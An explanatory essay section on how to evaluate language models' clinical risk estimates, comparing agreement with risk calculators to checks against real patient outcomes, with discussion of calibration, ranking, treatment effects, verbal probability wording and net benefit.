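A model can have a lower average error than another and still rank patients less well. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol to estimate survival for patients with five types of cancer in two large American datasets. In one dataset, its average error for prostate cancer was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 for a statistical model trained on similar patients. But its C-statistic, which measures ranking, was 0.75, compared with 0.82, and it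 ranked patients less well than the trained model for every cancer in both datasets. The evidence on calibration is unclear because the results section reports that GPT-5.6-Sol failed the calibration test for every cancer in both datasets, while the discussion reports that it passed for two cancers in one of them.

*AgentMD* compared 604 calculators with GPT-4's own judgment. For each calculator, it ranked the eligible intensive-care patients by the calculator's result and by GPT-4's estimate of their risk of dying in hospital. The calculator's ranking predicted deaths better for only 113 of the 604. This is weak evidence against calculators, since many were designed to predict other outcomes and most applied to fewer than 100 patients. Still, agreeing with a calculator won't necessarily improve a model's predictions, especially if the calculator was designed to predict a different outcome.

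### Objections to relying only on outcomes

Researchers can use a calculator to grade a new model the day it comes out, which is a reason to keep calculators despite these results. Grading models on what happens to patients takes longer. The Californian study's ten-year follow-up ended in December 2023, and its results appeared in September 2025. Even Matsumoto and colleagues, who used past records, ran GPT-5 in August 2025 and published in May 2026, after Kuo and colleagues had already tested GPT-5.3 Instant.

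Treatment also changes outcomes. Suppose a model correctly estimates a patient group's untreated risk at 20 percent, and doctors respond with a drug that prevents a quarter of events. Then 15 percent of the group have the event, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a third. An overly pessimistic prediction can also appear accurate if it leads doctors to withhold treatment from someone who would have recovered with it.

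A single outcome can't show whether one patient's estimate was right, either. This complicates the training of *TRIAGE* (2026), a system for predicting risk from hospital records, because the records show only whether each patient died, not the probability of death beforehand. If developers used the outcome as the target probability, the model would learn to answer only 0 or 100 percent.

These objections apply to calculators too, because their developers fitted most of them to outcomes, often from patients treated decades ago. Using a calculator as the answer key avoids collecting new outcomes but keeps any flaws in the old ones. Using past records also avoids most of the wait for outcomes. A researcher can give a current model a patient's 2013 record and check its prediction against what happened by 2023. The model may still have seen the data in training, which is why Zambrano Chaves and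 colleagues included a private dataset as well as a public one.

Researchers can account for treatment by recording it and stating whether the question is about risk with or without it. One patient's outcome provides little evidence about whether a predicted risk was accurate, but health systems have records for hundreds of thousands of patients.

Calculator results and patient outcomes are most useful as references when used together on the same patients. For each patient, a researcher can collect the calculator's result from checked inputs, the model's answer when asked to apply that calculator, and the model's own probability. Comparing the first two shows whether the model can read the record and apply the rule. Comparing the calculator's result and the model's own probability with outcomes shows which predicts better.

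If a model matches the PCE exactly for the men in the Chinese cohort, its risk estimates will be about 54 percent too high. Retraining it to read notes better would not correct this, because the calculator itself needs recalibrating. If the model instead gives a different answer from the calculator for a third of patients, its reading or arithmetic should be fixed first.

Before comparing the calibration of a model and a calculator, the researcher should recalibrate both on one group of local patients and test them on another. Otherwise, one may appear better calibrated only because its average prediction was already closer to the local event rate.

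### What agreement leaves untested

A calculator will often return a number for a patient it doesn't suit. In an emergency-department test of *AgentMD*, physicians reviewed 80 patient-calculator pairs. They rated 80.6 percent of the patients as eligible for the calculator and 10.6 percent as ineligible, with the rest in between. These patients had the most severe results for each calculator, so the rates may differ for other patients. A test that includes only suitable patients can't measure whether a model recognizes when a calculator doesn't suit a patient.

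Calculators also leave out relevant facts. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* lists several that the PCE omits, including calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, a marker of inflammation, a blood fat called lipoprotein(a), and genetics. If the PCE estimates a patient's risk at 10 percent and a model estimates 14 percent because a scan showed heavy calcium deposits, the model fails the agreement test. The model's estimate may well be right, but only outcomes from many such patients could confirm that.

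Patients may also get the risk in words, which can misrepresent a correct number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to words such as "unlikely". If a model uses the same scale when it writes, it may choose words that make a risk sound smaller than it is. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, giving the model a number from a statistical method doesn't solve the problem, because the distortion arises when the model puts the number into words.

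Persuasive explanations don't show that a model is accurate. In the bleeding study, two gastroenterologists rated Gemini's explanations second best among the five models, although its accuracy was the lowest, at 40 percent.

The hardest thing to test is whether the estimate improves care. One step in that direction is net benefit, which weighs the patients a doctor would correctly act on against those the doctor would act on unnecessarily:

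net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of patients with a predicted risk at or above the cut-off t who have the event, FP is the number at or above it who don't, and n is the total number of patients. At a cut-off of 50 percent, assuming that every patient with a brain hemorrhage would do badly scores 0.79 − 0.21, or about 0.59. Acting on GPT-5's probabilities scores 0.50, so they would have made decisions worse, even though GPT-5 ranked patients well. At a cut-off of 80 percent, GPT-5 scored 0.16 and assuming that every patient would do badly scored −0.03, but the older GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.35.

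Net benefit is calculated as if doctors always follow the estimate and acting on it helps. In practice, they may ignore a correct estimate or order an unnecessary scan because of a wrong one. Measuring the effect on patients requires a trial that randomly assigns some clinicians to receive the estimates and compares their patients' health with that of other clinicians' patients. The studies of language models described here all used past records, so no treating doctor saw the estimates in time to act on them.
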